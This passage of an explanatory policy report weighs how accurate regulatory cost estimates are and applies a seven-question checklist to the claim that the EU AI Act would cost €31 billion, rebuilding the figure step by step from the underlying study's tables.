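Later work has not changed the overall findings much. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) found 28 peer-reviewed studies of realized costs, but these covered only 13 of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules.

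In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Kopits and Wolverton list wrong baselines among the main causes of error. They recommend that an agency plan the retrospective study of a rule's costs when it adopts the rule, so that somebody collects the right data from the start. For SB 53, this would have meant asking developers to record their compliance hours from January 2026.

These results apply only partly to AI. Officials know roughly how many frontier developers there are, which removes one source of error, but they know less about how many models will cross a compute threshold. Engineers find cheaper ways to meet a fixed pollution limit over time, but a duty to test for dangerous abilities grows as the models improve, so new technology could raise the cost as well as lower it.

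The comparisons also cover only direct spending. They leave out disrupted production, distracted managers and slower innovation, so they don't measure the cost of delaying a model. A wide range around an official estimate is easier to defend than automatically halving or doubling it, which the comparisons don't justify.

### A checklist, applied to the €31 billion claim

Asking seven questions would have exposed most of these errors. The table applies them to the claim in the headline of Mueller's press release that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years.

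| Question | The €31 billion claim |
|---|---|
| Which version of the law? | The Commission's proposal of April 2021, which changed a great deal before it became law in 2024 |
| Which firms? | Everyone who spends money on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems |
| Which baseline? | Companies that meet none of the requirements already |
| One-off or yearly? | Yearly costs for 2021 to 2025, added together |
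| Which denominator? | None in the headline; the 17% behind it is a share of the cost of developing one €170,000 system |
| What is left out? | Certification, consultants and outside lawyers, along with any benefits |
| Who made it, and why? | A critic of the proposal, using figures from a study for the Commission, which was promoting it |

The study's tables are enough to rebuild the number. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

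| Assumption | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| High forecast of AI spending, all systems covered, no existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| Allow for existing practice and learning | €24.2 billion |
| Count only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| Use the low forecast of AI spending | €1.0 billion |

Nearly all the difference comes from the share of systems that the law covers. The 10% is an assumption, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. According to CEPS, the Center for Data Innovation's paper counted whole sectors as high-risk, which came to about 35% of the economy. Even that share would bring the total to only €8.5 billion.

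The study's estimate may also be too low. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 a yearly cost, but their projection counts it only in the year a system is developed. If the cost recurs over several years of use, the total should be higher.

The authors' interests are a reason to check the figures, but they don't show which figures are right. Tech Monitor describes the Center for Data Innovation's parent organization as a pro-industry think tank, and the CEPS researchers were defending their own work for the Commission. The CEPS researchers' main objection holds up because anyone can confirm it from the tables.

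The €31bn figure was still in use in March 2026, when it appeared in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion article by the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The figure may have another origin, but if it is Mueller's, it covers five years that ended before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems began to apply.
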